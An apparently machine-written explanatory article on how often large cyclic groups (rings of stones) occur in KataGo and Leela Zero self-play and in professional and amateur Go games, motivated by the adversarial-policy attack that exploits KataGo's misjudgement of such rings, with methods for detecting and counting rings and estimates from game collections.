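# How often large cyclic groups and other exploitable shapes occur in Go self-play and in human games

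## Go groups, self-play training and the attack that made rare shapes matter

Go is an old East Asian board game in which two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossings of a grid, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. Computers overtook the best human players in 2016 and 2017, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champions Lee Sedol and Ke Jie. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) presented an opponent that loses to human amateurs but beats KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program, in nearly every game. The opponent wins by luring KataGo into building a cyclic group, a large ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe.

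Rings of this kind are rare in ordinary games. How rare they are matters for explaining the mistake, because KataGo learned Go by playing against itself, as did Leela Zero, an older open-source program with the same weakness.

### Stones, chains and eyes

A full-size board has 19 lines each way, which makes 361 points. Stones don't move once they are placed, but the opponent can capture and remove them. A player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Computer Go mostly uses a scoring system in which each side's score is the number of points it occupies or surrounds.

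A stone's liberties are the empty points next to it along the lines. A stone in the open centre has four liberties, one on the side of the board has three, and one in the corner has two (British Go Association, *How to Play*). Stones of one colour that are next to each other along the lines form a chain and share their liberties, so two black stones side by side in the open centre have six. Diagonal contact does not count. To capture a chain of any size, the opponent fills its last liberty and removes all its stones at once. A chain with one liberty left is in atari. For example, if a lone white stone in the centre has black stones on three of its four sides, Black can capture it on the next move unless White prevents it.

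Players mostly think in larger units than chains. Two diagonally adjacent black stones in open space are separate chains, but Black can join them by playing on either of two empty points. If White takes one, Black can take the other. Stones that are loosely connected like this but hard to separate form a group.

A group stays on the board permanently if it has two eyes, which are empty spaces that it encloses. Most rules forbid a player to place a stone where it would have no liberties, unless it captures something. If a black chain encloses a single empty point and White has filled every outside liberty, White may play on that point, because the move takes the last liberty and captures the chain. If the chain encloses two separate points, White would have to fill both, and the first of those moves is illegal. Six stones near a corner are enough to make two eyes, with four in a row on the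 second line, starting at the side edge, one below the second stone and one below the fourth. The eyes are the corner point and the point two along from it.

A group with two eyes is alive, meaning the opponent cannot capture it. A surrounded group that can neither make two eyes nor fight its way out is usually dead, even if it stays on the board until the end of the game. Some eyes are false. If the stones around an empty point belong to separate chains, the opponent may be able to put one of those chains in atari from outside, and the owner then has to fill the eye to save it.

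The ko rule stops endless repetition. Say Black captures a single white stone, and the black stone that did it now has just one liberty, the point where the white stone stood. If White could retake at once, the board would be back where it was, and the two players could go on like that for ever. So White must play somewhere else first, usually a threat that Black has to answer, and may retake after that. Some rule sets add superko, which forbids any play that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. (Go players also call such repetitions cycles. They have nothing to do with cyclic groups.)

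Wang and colleagues describe a cyclic group as one that "loops around and connects to itself". For example, Black's stones might form a closed ring around four white stones, while other white stones surround the ring from outside. Whether the ring lives depends on eyes and liberties, as with any other group. It can survive if it has two eyes anywhere along its length, or if Black captures the stones inside or breaks through the stones outside. Otherwise, White can fill the liberties on both sides and capture the ring. This description is enough for now, but counting such groups requires a stricter definition.

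### How a program learns from its own games

KataGo and Leela Zero both follow the design of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing itself. AlphaZero's core is a neural network, a large formula whose numbers change gradually during training. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) write the network as (p, v) = f(z), where z is a position, p gives a probability for each possible next move, and v is the expected result of the game.

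Search improves on this first guess. The program follows lines of play forward from the current position and adds one new position at a time; the number of positions it examines before a move is its number of visits. At each fork it picks the move with the highest value of

V + α · p · √N / (1 + n)

Here V is the average predicted result, for the player whose turn it is, of the positions already examined after that move. N counts the visits so far to all moves at the fork, n counts the visits to this one, and α is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that the network favours and the search has hardly tried. The bonus is proportional to p, so a move to which the network gives one chance in a thousand has the same bonus before its first visit as a move with one chance in two has after its 499th. Search can therefore overrule the network, but most of its visits go to moves the network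 already favours.

In self-play, the program plays both sides of a game in this way. For each position, it stores how the search divided its visits among the moves and, once the game is over, who won. Training then adjusts the network so that p comes closer to the search's division of visits and v to the actual results. The improved network plays the next batch of games, and the program discards the oldest stored games. This works because looking ahead produces better examples than the network could alone. Plaat (2026) makes this point about AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor, in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs. AlphaGo Zero examined 1,600 positions for each move and played 4.9 million games in three days. KataGo also started from random play and used no human games, according to its developer, Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*.

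Wu trained KataGo's network to predict who will own each point of the board at the end of the game, as well as who will win. Wu's intuition for why this helps involves a game that the program loses because it judged some stones safe and the opponent captured them. If the network learns only from the result, it may need many such games to learn which part of the board caused the loss, whereas a record of ownership identifies the stones directly. Training on ownership can therefore correct the kind of error about rings that the attack exploits, but only if the error occurs in a game and the opponent punishes it. In self-play, the opponent is the same program and misjudges the stones in the same way.

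Any network trained by self-play learns from positions that its own games reach and has to extrapolate to all others. The positions it reaches, called its state coverage, are a tiny fraction of those possible in Go. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate of about 10^172 possible states and put the training of the KataGo network they attacked at 56.6 million games, which is roughly 10^10 positions at a few hundred per game. Playing more games could not close this gap, but that usually doesn't matter, because a network trained on many corner fights will handle a new one well. Problems arise when a position differs from the training games in a way that affects the result.

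Designers try to widen the range of positions that self-play covers. In the AlphaZero chess training that McGrath and colleagues studied, the program drew its first thirty moves (counting both sides) at random, with the odds weighted by visits, and added random noise to the network's move probabilities. Plaat also lists a very high number of games and a strong exploration term in the search, and writes that exploration "should make sure" that enough new positions come up. This is an aim, and one can find out whether it is met for a particular shape only by looking at the games. A more direct remedy is the seeded game, which starts from a chosen position instead of an empty board, but a developer has to know which positions to choose.

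### The attack on KataGo

Wang and colleagues expected KataGo's simple weaknesses to be gone already, because self-play tends to find simple exploits and train the program out of them. To look for harder ones, they trained an adversary against a victim, a frozen KataGo network that could not learn from its defeats. The adversary was a much smaller network that started from random weights and trained only to beat this one opponent. The team calls this procedure victim-play. The training data included only positions with the adversary to move, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than copy it. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to choose KataGo's replies. This requires the attacker to be able to run the victim's network on any position, but not to see its weights.

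An untrained adversary would lose every game against the strongest version of KataGo and learn little, so the team used a series of increasingly strong opponents. The adversary first met an early, weak KataGo network playing without search. It moved up to a later network each time it won more than half its games, and after reaching the strongest one it faced more and more search, up to 131,072 visits a move. A previous adversary had found a simpler trick, getting KataGo to pass too soon when KataGo played without search. The team blocked this with a hand-written rule about passing and trained a second adversary from scratch, which found the ring attack. Its training took about 1.01 million games, less than 2 percent of KataGo's total, but 14 percent as much computing power, because games against an opponent that searches deeply take more computation.

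The adversary used 600 visits a move. It won all 1,000 games against the strongest KataGo network playing without search. When KataGo used 4,096 visits a move, which the team estimates makes it far stronger than the best humans, the adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games. These victims played without the passing rule, so the rule did not create the weakness. At ten million visits, where KataGo would need more than an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games. With only 50 games the margin of error is wide, roughly 58 to 84 percent, but even the low end is more than half.

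The team's page of sample games, *Adversarial policies in Go*, shows six wins against KataGo at ten million visits, by margins of 89.5 to 167.5 points on a board of 361 intersections. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99 percent for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the ring is captured.

The adversary wins with little general skill at Go. On a public server it ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice's grade. A human can also carry out the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and an expert player, studied the adversary's games and then beat both KataGo and Leela Zero, each at 100,000 visits, without a computer's help. The adversary itself did much worse against Leela Zero, winning 8 games out of 132, but it had trained only against KataGo and its search still predicted KataGo's replies. Both programs misjudge the same shape, and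 the weakness has been hard to remove. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) still beat versions of KataGo that had trained on games seeded with such rings.

In their analysis of one of the adversary's wins, Wang and colleagues pass on a suggestion from Wu that programs like KataGo have difficulty judging cyclic groups, which are normally very rare. Wu's remark deserves weight because he developed KataGo, but it is an expert's impression and no count supports it. It leaves open how rare these groups are in self-play and in human games, and whether they are rare because strong players have good reasons to avoid them or because self-play settled on other ways of playing and never reached them.

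## How to define and count a large cyclic group

Any figure for how often cyclic groups occur depends on what counts as one. In the online discussion *Go has been un-solved*, KataGo's developer, Wu, said that small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, are "absurdly common" in KataGo's training data, but that large rings that are not already strong or alive for some other reason probably occur in fewer than 0.1 percent of games. A program that counted every closed loop would therefore find loops almost everywhere, and nearly all of them would be harmless. A useful count needs a test for whether a chain closes on itself, followed by filters to remove rings that would do no harm if misjudged.

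### Rings as chains with a hole

The simplest case is a solid chain, whose stones all join along the lines. The program treats every other point as background, whether empty or occupied, and divides the background into regions by repeated flood fills. Each fill starts at one background point and spreads through neighbouring background points until it can go no further. A region that doesn't touch the edge of the board is a hole, and a chain with a hole is a ring.

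The fill has to take diagonal steps, although stones connect only along the lines. *From Frames to Features* (Lanners, 2026) gives the general rule that, in a black-and-white image, either the shape or the background must connect diagonally as well as along the lines, but not both. For example, suppose seven black stones surround a single empty point, with one corner missing. The two ends of the chain touch only diagonally, so the loop is open. A fill that moved only along the lines could not leave the middle point and would wrongly find a hole, whereas a fill with diagonal steps gets out through the missing corner. The middle point is still an eye, because captures work along the lines, so a program needs separate fills for holes and eyes.

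A formula gives the same answer without any filling:

holes = 1 − (stones − adjacent pairs + solid 2×2 blocks)

An adjacent pair is two stones of the chain next to each other along the lines. Building the chain one stone at a time shows why the formula works. With a single stone, the bracket equals 1. A new stone that touches the chain at one place adds one stone and one pair, so the bracket doesn't change. A stone that touches it at two places adds two pairs and closes a loop, so the bracket drops by 1. If that loop is only a square of four stones, it has no space inside, and the last term adds the 1 back. *Bicovariograms and Euler characteristic of regular sets* (Lachièze-Rey, 2015) uses this count, a well-known result in geometry, to find the number of pieces minus the number of holes in a digital image.

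For example, 16 stones around a 3×3 space form the outline of a 5×5 square. Each stone has two neighbours in the ring, which makes 16 pairs. The count is 16 − 16 + 0 = 0, so there is one hole. Removing any one stone also removes two pairs, so the count becomes 15 − 14 + 0 = 1 and there is no hole.

| Shape | Stones | Adjacent pairs | Solid 2×2 blocks | Holes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring round a 3×3 space | 16 | 16 | 0 | 1 |
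| The same ring with one stone missing | 15 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| The same ring with a stone added in an inside corner | 17 | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| Straight wall across the whole board | 19 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The formula gives the same result whichever stone is missing, but the location of the gap matters on the board. White stones inside can connect to the outside through a gap in the middle of a side, but not through a gap at a corner, because stones don't connect diagonally. If White holds both the missing corner and the inside point diagonal to it, the stones there form a crosscut, with two stones of each colour facing each other diagonally. The ring is then broken, but the group inside is still surrounded. When Wu broke the ring in this way in positions that KataGo had misjudged, KataGo no longer misjudged them. Surrounding an enemy group is therefore not enough to cause the error, and a count of surrounded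 groups would include positions that don't cause it.

Wang and colleagues found signs of the same distinction inside KataGo's network. They compared the network's internal signals for two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one without. The signals were fairly similar at layer 25, but a few differed strongly at layer 26.

### Removing the harmless rings

The program can exclude small rings, such as the eight stones that fully surround a single point, by setting a minimum number of points for the hole. The minimum is a matter of choice, so a careful count would give results for several, such as 4, 9 and 16 points.

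The hole should also contain an enemy group, because a ring around empty space encloses ordinary territory and is usually alive. In one sample game on *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary first builds a sizable group in the centre, and the victim then forms its ring around that group. The size limit is still needed, because players often put a few stones inside an opponent's small eye to stop it from becoming two eyes.

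What remains includes many rings that White could never capture. David Benson's 1976 test finds the clearest cases, chains that survive even if the opponent plays any number of moves in a row and the owner always passes. In the rules of KataGo (2021), such a group is "pass-alive". For Black, the test starts with all black chains and all the regions that they enclose, this time connecting points only along the lines. A region is vital to a chain if every empty point in it is a liberty of that chain. White stones may stand in the region. The program then repeats two steps until nothing changes:

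1. Remove every chain that has fewer than two vital regions.
2. Remove every region that borders a removed chain.

The remaining chains are unconditionally alive. The older program GNU Go also includes open-source code for finding such chains, available in Debian as *unconditional.c*.

Benson's test never passes a chain that White could capture, but it misses most chains that are safe in practice. For example, it fails the 16-stone ring round an empty 3×3 space because the centre point does not touch the ring, so the space is not vital, although Black could easily make two eyes there. Niu and Müller, in *An Improved Safety Solver for Computer Go*, ran the test on the final positions of 31 amateur games, when most of the fighting is over. It proved only 103 of 1,123 chains safe (9.2 percent), and 10.1 percent in 27 final positions from a professional's games. If rings are like other chains,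 a count that relies on Benson's test alone to rule out safe rings will still include many that a strong player would never worry about.

A stronger filter lets the owner answer each attacking move. Niu and Müller's full solver did this by search, with up to 200 seconds per region, and proved 46.6 percent of the amateur chains safe. Most areas with more than 18 empty points were too large for it. Using KataGo to judge which rings are safe would be quicker, but it would also discard the rings that KataGo wrongly rates as safe.

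A weak large cyclic group is a ring that the best available safety test cannot prove alive, with a hole larger than the chosen size and an enemy group inside. A program can apply this definition to any position. Wu's category is narrower because it excludes groups that are "already strong". That is a player's judgement, so a person would have to check the groups the program finds.

### Loose links, missing stones and walls

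Real rings are often groups of several chains, which the *Computer Go Glossary* calls "loosely connected". That term is too vague for a program to apply. One workable rule covers the most common loose link, two diagonal stones with both joining points empty. The program treats both points as filled and then runs the ring test.

This rule misses rings with wider gaps that White still cannot cut, and it accepts some rings that White can break with one move that threatens two links at once. Only search can settle such cases, and Niu and Müller's solver uses it to prove that neighbouring chains can connect. Lanners's rule also allows the opposite pairing, in which stones connect diagonally and the background does not. That would detect every diagonal link in one step, but it would also count a ring with a crosscut as closed, and Wu saw the misjudgement disappear in those positions.

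Some rings are connected through their eyes. An eye that looks false from the stones around it can be real if those stones connect around the loop. Players call a group that lives on such eyes a two-headed dragon. *False eyes and snakes*, which collects a few professional examples, also describes groups whose chains never join. Each chain touches at least two of the shared eyes, so the opponent cannot put any of them in atari. A test for solid chains would classify such a group as several open pieces. Filling in the eyes before running the test closes the ring. Benson's test then proves all the chains alive, so the group belongs in a count of large rings but not in a count of weak ones.

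A ring with one stone missing has no hole, though its owner may close it on the next move. Checking the board after every move, rather than only at the end of the game, finds rings whenever they close. To find rings that never close, the program can add a stone at each empty point in turn and test again. It should report these near-rings separately because a single stone changes KataGo's evaluation so much.

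Walls that run from edge to edge are easier to handle. Such a wall can trap a group against the side of the board, as a ring traps one in the centre, but it does not link back to itself. Both regions beside it reach the edge, so neither is a hole. In code, the simplest method is to add a border of background points round the board and fill from there. Any background region the fill cannot reach is a hole. *The Extended Persistent Homology Transform of manifolds with boundary* (2022) uses the same border for digital images.

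### Any ring, a weak ring and a captured ring

A program could use this test to report three rates. The rate of all large rings, including safe ones, measures how often a network encounters the shape. The rate of weak large rings measures how often misjudging one could decide a game, and Wu's estimate of under 0.1 percent is for this rate. The rate of captured rings measures how often the misjudged stones are captured, which lets training correct the mistake.

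There can't be more captured rings than weak ones, and there may be far fewer. In self-play, the attacker shares the defender's misjudgement of the ring and may not try to capture it. In human games, a player who sees that a large group is lost often resigns before it is captured. A database with no captured rings may therefore still contain weak ones.

The rate also depends on whether we count games, as players and commentators do, or positions, which are what a network trains on. Suppose games last 250 moves and one in 1,000 contains a weak ring, which stands for 50 moves. The rate is then 1 in 1,000 per game but 1 in 5,000 per position.

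A database search for cycles may also turn up repeating positions, such as triple ko. In a triple ko, three kos are open at once, so a player who may not yet retake in one can always capture in another, and the whole board eventually repeats. Under one of the rule sets that KataGo supports, the game then ends with "no result". Counting these games does not measure how often rings occur, because a ring is visible in a single position, while a repetition is found by comparing positions from different moments of a game.

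### Why surveys of patterns miss rings

Researchers have mined large collections of Go games for recurring shapes, and it might seem that they would have come across rings already. Baudiš and Moudřík (2012), in *On Move Pattern Trends in a Large Go Games Corpus*, described every move by the stones around it and a few facts such as whether it captured anything. They wanted to relate these patterns to players' strength and style. They measured distance from the move as

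d = |x| + |y| + max(|x|, |y|)

where x and y are the steps across and up, and used windows with d up to 9. Along a line, that reaches four points. Even the 16-stone ring does not fit. From a stone in the middle of one side, the far corners are four steps across and two up, which gives d = 10, and from any other stone of the ring the farthest corner is more distant still. A larger window would not help much, because two rings with different outlines would count as different patterns, and Baudiš and Moudřík kept only the 500 most frequent patterns.

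A program that looks at the whole board avoids both problems. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) had language models write short Python functions that take a Go position and return true or false. One function compares how many stones each side has in chains with only one or two liberties. The ring test would fit this format. But Press and Golubev were looking for ideas that explain good moves, so they kept a function only if it was true at least one percentage point more often in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones, all from games between players of at least 7 dan (a high rank). This rule would exclude any shape that occurs in fewer than 1 percent of winning positions, however important it is when it does occur.

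Two further choices make rings harder to detect. KataGo decided which positions were winning, so it could have put a position in the wrong set if it misjudged a weak ring. The winning positions also had leads of 7.5 to 15 points, while a large ring at stake can be worth far more. To count rings, a researcher could keep the format, write the function by hand and drop the requirement that the shape favour the winner.

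### How many games a count needs

A program may find no rings in a sample even if the rate is above zero. If a fraction p of games contains a ring, the chance that n independent games contain none is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. So if n games contain no ring, the rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. To support Wu's figure of under 0.1 percent at that confidence, a researcher would need 3,000 games without a weak ring.

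Small samples can miss rare events. Wang and colleagues' original adversary won none of 50 games against a later KataGo network that was trained partly on games seeded with rings and used 32 visits a move. By the 3/n rule, the adversary's true win rate could still have been as high as about 6 percent. Against the same network at 11 visits, it won 119 of 2,050 games, or 5.8 percent. At that rate, about one in twenty runs of 50 games would contain no wins.

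Measuring a rate takes many more games than showing that it is low. If one game in 10,000 contains a weak ring, a researcher needs about a million games to find 100 cases, and even then the margin of error is about 20 percent either way. Press and Golubev required nearly all runs of a function to take no more than 2 milliseconds per position. At that speed, a single processor could check a million games of 250 moves in about six days, which is manageable.

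Errors in the test are a bigger worry. If it misses half of all rings, finding none in n games raises the upper limit on the true rate from 3/n to 6/n. False alarms are worse when the shape is rare. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000 games and the test wrongly reports a ring in 1 game in 1,000, a million games would produce about 100 real cases and 1,000 false ones, so a person would have to check every hit. The 3/n rule also assumes that the games are independent and come from the population in question. Thousands of games from one version of KataGo would be weak evidence about earlier or later versions, which may play in a different style.

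## What human game records show

Nobody appears to have published a systematic count of large rings in human games, though one may exist in Chinese, Japanese or Korean Go writing, which is hard for outsiders to search. The available evidence is a short list of professional games, the impressions of a few experts and some amateur examples. Nearly all the examples are two-headed dragons, which are rings that live on eyes that look false. Players notice these because they break a familiar rule, but rarely comment on rings that live or die in an ordinary way.

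### Five professional games

Players usually check an eye by looking at its diagonal points. Landman's mathematical chapter on eyes gives the traditional rule that the owner must control every point next to the eye, plus one diagonal point if the eye is in a corner, two if it is on the side of the board and three if it is in the middle. Otherwise the eye looks false.

The rule can fail for a ring. Suppose a white ring consists of two curved chains whose ends meet at two empty points, A and B, and Black holds enough of the diagonals to make both eyes look false. After Black fills every other liberty, each chain still has A and B. A black stone at A would have no liberties and would capture nothing, because both chains would still have B, so most rulesets forbid the move. The same is true of B, so White is alive. If Black could break the ring by occupying B, A would be the last liberty of both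 chains, and Black could capture them by playing there.

In *False eyes and snakes*, the Dutch mathematician Andries Brouwer lists five professional games in which a group's life depended on an eye of this kind. He calls these groups "circular snakes", and all five belonged to White.

| Date | Players | Event | How the ring lived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 June 1967 | Kang Cheolmin and Yoon Kihyun | Youth Cup final, Korea | One ordinary eye and three that separate chains shared around the loop |
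| 5 November 1969 | Ishigure Ikuro and Shinohara Masami | Oza preliminaries, Japan | One chain ran round the loop, so Black could not make the eye false by playing on its diagonal |
| 3 November 1988 | Nakano Hironari and Hotta Seiji | Honinbo preliminaries, Japan | Black could leave White only one ordinary eye, but the loop made another one real |
| 20 August 2016 | Kim Jiseok and Choi Cheolhan | KB Baduk League, Korea | Two eyes, at least one of which looked false, and a ko that Black could not win |
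| 23 September 2019 | Ueno Asami and Ichiriki Ryo | Ryusei final, Japan | White had enough ko threats to win the ko that made the second eye |

The 2016 game shows how much can depend on such a ring. Kim, playing White, made his group alive by playing J2. One of its two eyes, K1 on the bottom edge, looks false by the diagonal rule. Choi had a black group trapped inside the ring, and his remaining hope was to cut the ring by starting a ko at Q5. Kim could take the ko, ignore Choi's threat elsewhere and then capture at O6, which would kill the black group. Choi had one threat that Kim had to answer, at M1, but Kim then had his own at F1.

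trout, in *Okjib hwal(Korean term for living without 2 complete eyes)*, a forum thread about this game, wrote that 49 years had passed since the previous example. Another member of the forum checked the Korean news report behind the claim and found that it covered only official games between professionals in Korea. Landman calls such positions "extremely rare, but not unknown" and cites a 1989 commentary on a game of Hotta's, probably the 1988 game on Brouwer's list.

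All five rings lived, because Brouwer was collecting groups that an unusual eye had saved. His list therefore can't show how often rings die in professional games, the way they do in the attack on KataGo. Some of the rings were in danger, though. In the 1969, 1988 and 2016 games, White needed a particular move to save the group, and in the 2019 game White needed to win a ko.

### From five games to a rate

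*Moves to Unique Game* (Kierulf, 2017) reports that GoGoD, a commercial collection of game records, held almost 90,000 professional games in May 2017. Four of Brouwer's five games had taken place by then. Four in 90,000 is about 0.004 percent. If weak large rings occurred in 0.1 percent of games, the upper limit Wu suggested, a collection of that size would contain about 90.

Other collections give much the same result. *PGD* (2022) describes a dataset of 98,043 professional games from 1950 to 2021, a period that includes all five games on the list. GoGoD had grown to more than 124,700 games by July 2024 (GoGoD, 2024), though some were played on smaller boards or by computers.

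| Collection | Games | Listed rings by that date | Rate | Rings expected at 0.1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoGoD, May 2017 | about 90,000 | 4 | 0.0044 percent | 90 |
| PGD, 1950–2021 | 98,043 | 5 | 0.0051 percent | 98 |
| GoGoD, July 2024 | 124,700 | 5 | 0.0040 percent | 125 |

These rates are inferred and give only a rough lower bound. Brouwer presents his list as a set of examples and did not draw it from any of these collections. A forum thread on the 2016 game doubled the number of known cases from two to four. The Korean report mentioned only the games of 1967 and 2016. In the thread, John Fairbairn, a writer on Go history, added the 1988 game and recalled a book that mentioned another from "around 20 years" earlier. Brouwer then found that game, played in 1969, in his own unsorted files. The list also has no game from a Chinese event, although China is one of the strongest Go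 countries, so more cases may well exist.

A larger gap comes from the kind of ring Brouwer was looking for. A ring can be weak without any unusual eye. It might have one ordinary eye and be racing to capture the stones around it, or have no eyes and need to break out. Such a ring would not qualify for the list if it was captured or escaped. The difference between 4 rings and 90 therefore doesn't rule out a rate of 0.1 percent, because most of the 90 might be of these other types.

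Chance is a smaller source of uncertainty. If the four cases occurred at random, the expected number could plausibly be anywhere from one to ten, a rate of 0.001 to 0.011 percent. Even the top of that range is about a ninth of Wu's limit. An argument for a much higher rate of weak rings would have to rely on missing games or on rings without an unusual eye.

Another error could instead make the 0.004 percent estimate too high. Brouwer could include any professional game he heard of, while the collections hold only some of the games professionals play. Asia Economy's *Is Counting Rare in Professional Go?* reports that Korean professionals alone played 328 games in the first fifteen days of April 2024. At that pace they would play about 8,000 a year, whereas PGD averages fewer than 1,400 a year for all countries. Two-headed dragons that decide the fate of a large group could therefore be even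 rarer among all professional games, unless the unrecorded games contain many that nobody reported.

A proper count could use existing data. *The ProfessionAl Go annotation datasEt (PAGE)* (2022) covers 98,525 professional games and includes KataGo's prediction, after every move, of who will own each point. A researcher could run a ring test on those games and compare the predictions with what happened to each ring. Pooling the collections would not help much because they share sources. PAGE and PGD take their games from the same website, and *Database of Go Games* (2000), Brouwer's collection of more than 88,888 games, draws partly on GoGoD.

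### Wu's impression of professional play

Wu based his figure of under 0.1 percent partly on following professional Go. As far as he could tell, a notable case comes up only every few years in top-level tournaments and league games, and it usually makes news in the Go world. The 2016 and 2019 games were both reported, one by a Korean Go site and the other by the *American Go E-Journal*. The full list is sparser than one case every few years, with gaps of 2, 19, 28 and 3 years.

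The rate implied by "every few years" depends on which games one counts. One case every three years, at PGD's average of about 1,360 games a year, is one in roughly 4,100 games, or 0.024 percent. If only 500 of those games a year were at the level Wu had in mind, the rate would be one in 1,500, or 0.07 percent. Both rates are consistent with his limit. They cover only notable cases, so they may miss a weak ring in a preliminary game if its owner quietly connects it to safety.

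Wu, under his online name lightvector, said in *Ars Technica article about go* that such positions are so rare in professional games that it is hard to find enough natural examples to train on. This is somewhat better evidence than a general impression because he needed the examples for KataGo, though he did not say how many games he had searched or how many rings he found. The arithmetic supports him, since even at a rate of 0.1 percent, the 2024 edition of GoGoD would contain only about 125 games with a weak ring, and those rings would differ in size, in eyes and in how firmly their stones connect.

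### How resignation changes the record

Professionals rarely play a lost game to the end. Of the 328 Korean games in April 2024, the players finished and counted the score in 57, or 17 percent. In the last rounds of the 2023 Samsung Cup, an international tournament, players did so in one of 17 games. According to Asia Economy, this is because professionals would rather resign than wait for a mistake.

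If a player resigns early, the capture of a ring can be missing from the record, but a ring that had already formed will still be there. A player can also resign before a ring closes, or before the move that would have saved it.

The 2019 Ryusei final, which Brouwer lists, nearly ended in resignation before its ring formed. Ueno, playing Black, had cut off a large white group and taken away its eye shape. According to Power (2019) in *The Power Report*, the players watching from the pressroom thought around move 180 that Ichiriki was about to resign. Ueno then made a mistake at move 181, and Ichiriki saved the group by linking its two long tails through a point that looked like a false eye. He won the game and the title.

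In a 1998 amateur game, Black resigned even though his group in the lower left could have lived. TMark (2013), in *1001 GoGoD games for your Coffee Break #26*, describes finding the printed record at the World Amateur Go Championship in Tokyo and being unable to see why Black had resigned. A reader of the post pointed out that after a move at D9, Black could make the second eye at either D8 or A7. The eye at A7 would look false, but White could not put any of the stones around it in atari. When the other players asked the loser why he had not seen this, he muttered something about different rules and left. The ring would have formed only through moves that nobody played, so even a perfect search of the record would not count it.

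### Amateur and online games

Captured rings may be more common in the games of most amateurs, who are much weaker than the players at that championship, but no one has published a count that tests this. *Evaluating Go Game Records for Prediction of Player Attributes* (2015) notes that weak players often continue lost games to the end because they have miscounted the score or hope that the opponent will blunder. Large captures should therefore appear on the board more often than in professional records. Weaker players also leave groups in danger that a professional would have secured.

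The examples are anecdotes. In Sensei's Library's *Forum for False Eye Life*, one player mentions that something similar came up in one of his own games. A British 4-dan amateur replied to TMark's post with a position in which he could have lived with a kind of false eye he had not seen before, but that line wasn't played either, and another reader doubted that it was the same shape. Someone in trout's thread wrote, however, that players are used to seeing small versions, and Wu said much the same about small rings in KataGo's games.

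Players in East Asia know the shape. The Korean name, *okjib hwal*, means living with a false eye. TMark gives three Japanese names, which translate as double-headed snake life, double-dragon life and false eye life, and Fairbairn mentions a Chinese name meaning two-headed snake. These names would help anyone searching for more cases, but they are weak evidence of how often the shape occurs, since players also name shapes they meet mainly in problem books.

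Online servers hold far more games than the professional collections, which makes them better suited to measuring a very low rate. Their recent records are harder to use, however, because some players have made rings deliberately to beat bots since the attack on KataGo became public. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, a forum thread about the attack, members worked out how to surround a ring from inside and outside, and one posted a win over a KataGo bot. A poster on the Chinese video site Bilibili also appears to have repeated the attack, giving KataGo a nine-stone head start. On the server KGS, Kellin Pelrine, the expert who had beaten KataGo and Leela Zero by hand, used rings to defeat a leading bot in 14 games out of 15, according to FAR AI's *Human games*. At the rate implied by Brouwer's list, it would take about 315,000 professional games to produce 14 rings. A count of online games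 would therefore have to exclude games against bots or stop at the date when the attack became public.

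## What is known about KataGo and Leela Zero self-play

Nobody appears to have published a direct count of large rings in the self-play games of KataGo or Leela Zero. The main figure for KataGo is Wu's estimate that weak large rings arise naturally in fewer than 0.1 percent of games. There does not seem to be an estimate for Leela Zero. There is good evidence that Leela Zero misevaluates rings, but not of how often they appeared in its training.

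### What the 0.1 percent figure rests on

Wu gave the 0.1 percent figure while explaining why KataGo had never learned to judge rings, and he qualified it with "probably". He based it on the rarity of notable cases in top professional games and on how quickly KataGo began to learn about rings once its training deliberately included them. He did not say that he had searched any self-play games, and he gave no minimum size for a large ring or test for whether one was already safe. He said he was more than 70 percent confident in his broader explanation of the mistake, which combines the network's design with a shortage of examples, but he gave no confidence level for the 0.1 percent figure.

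Two other statements agree with this estimate, but they also come from Wu. Wu, posting as lightvector, wrote that KataGo's faulty way of judging groups works on "99.9%+" of the data in natural games, which is the same estimate stated in reverse. Wang and colleagues call rings "very uncommon in normal play", in an overview of known weaknesses that draws largely on discussions with Wu. The figure is therefore one expert's judgement, though few people are better placed to make it.

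Professional games are also an imperfect guide to self-play. Professionals nearly always use the full-size board, while KataGo trains on many sizes. Wang and colleagues report that, by default, only 35 percent of KataGo's training games are on the 19×19 board, and 11 percent are on boards smaller than 12×12, where their adversary never set up a ring. If weak rings occurred in 0.1 percent of full-size games and never on smaller boards, the rate over all training games would be only 0.035 percent. There is also reason to expect more rings in self-play, because a professional who sees that a ring is in danger will try to connect it to safety, whereas KataGo evaluates the ring as already safe and may leave it as it is.

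### The inference from seeding

In mid-December 2022, KataGo's training run began to start a small share of self-play games from positions with rings already on the board. Wu used the result to argue that rings must have been much rarer before. His argument has five steps:

1. KataGo badly misjudged large rings even after tens of millions of ordinary games.
2. Seeded games then made up a few tenths of a percent of the total.
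3. Within two months, the network's preferred moves and predicted results had shifted dramatically in many ring positions, and they were still improving.
4. A few tenths of a percent is therefore enough to start the learning.
5. If ordinary self-play had produced such positions at a similar rate, the learning would have started earlier, so the natural rate must have been much lower.

The seeded share was even smaller at first, roughly 0.08 percent of games according to a message from Wu that Wang and colleagues quote. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, it grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found more kinds of ring and the project added them. If weak rings had already been occurring in 0.1 percent of games, the first seeds would have less than doubled their number.

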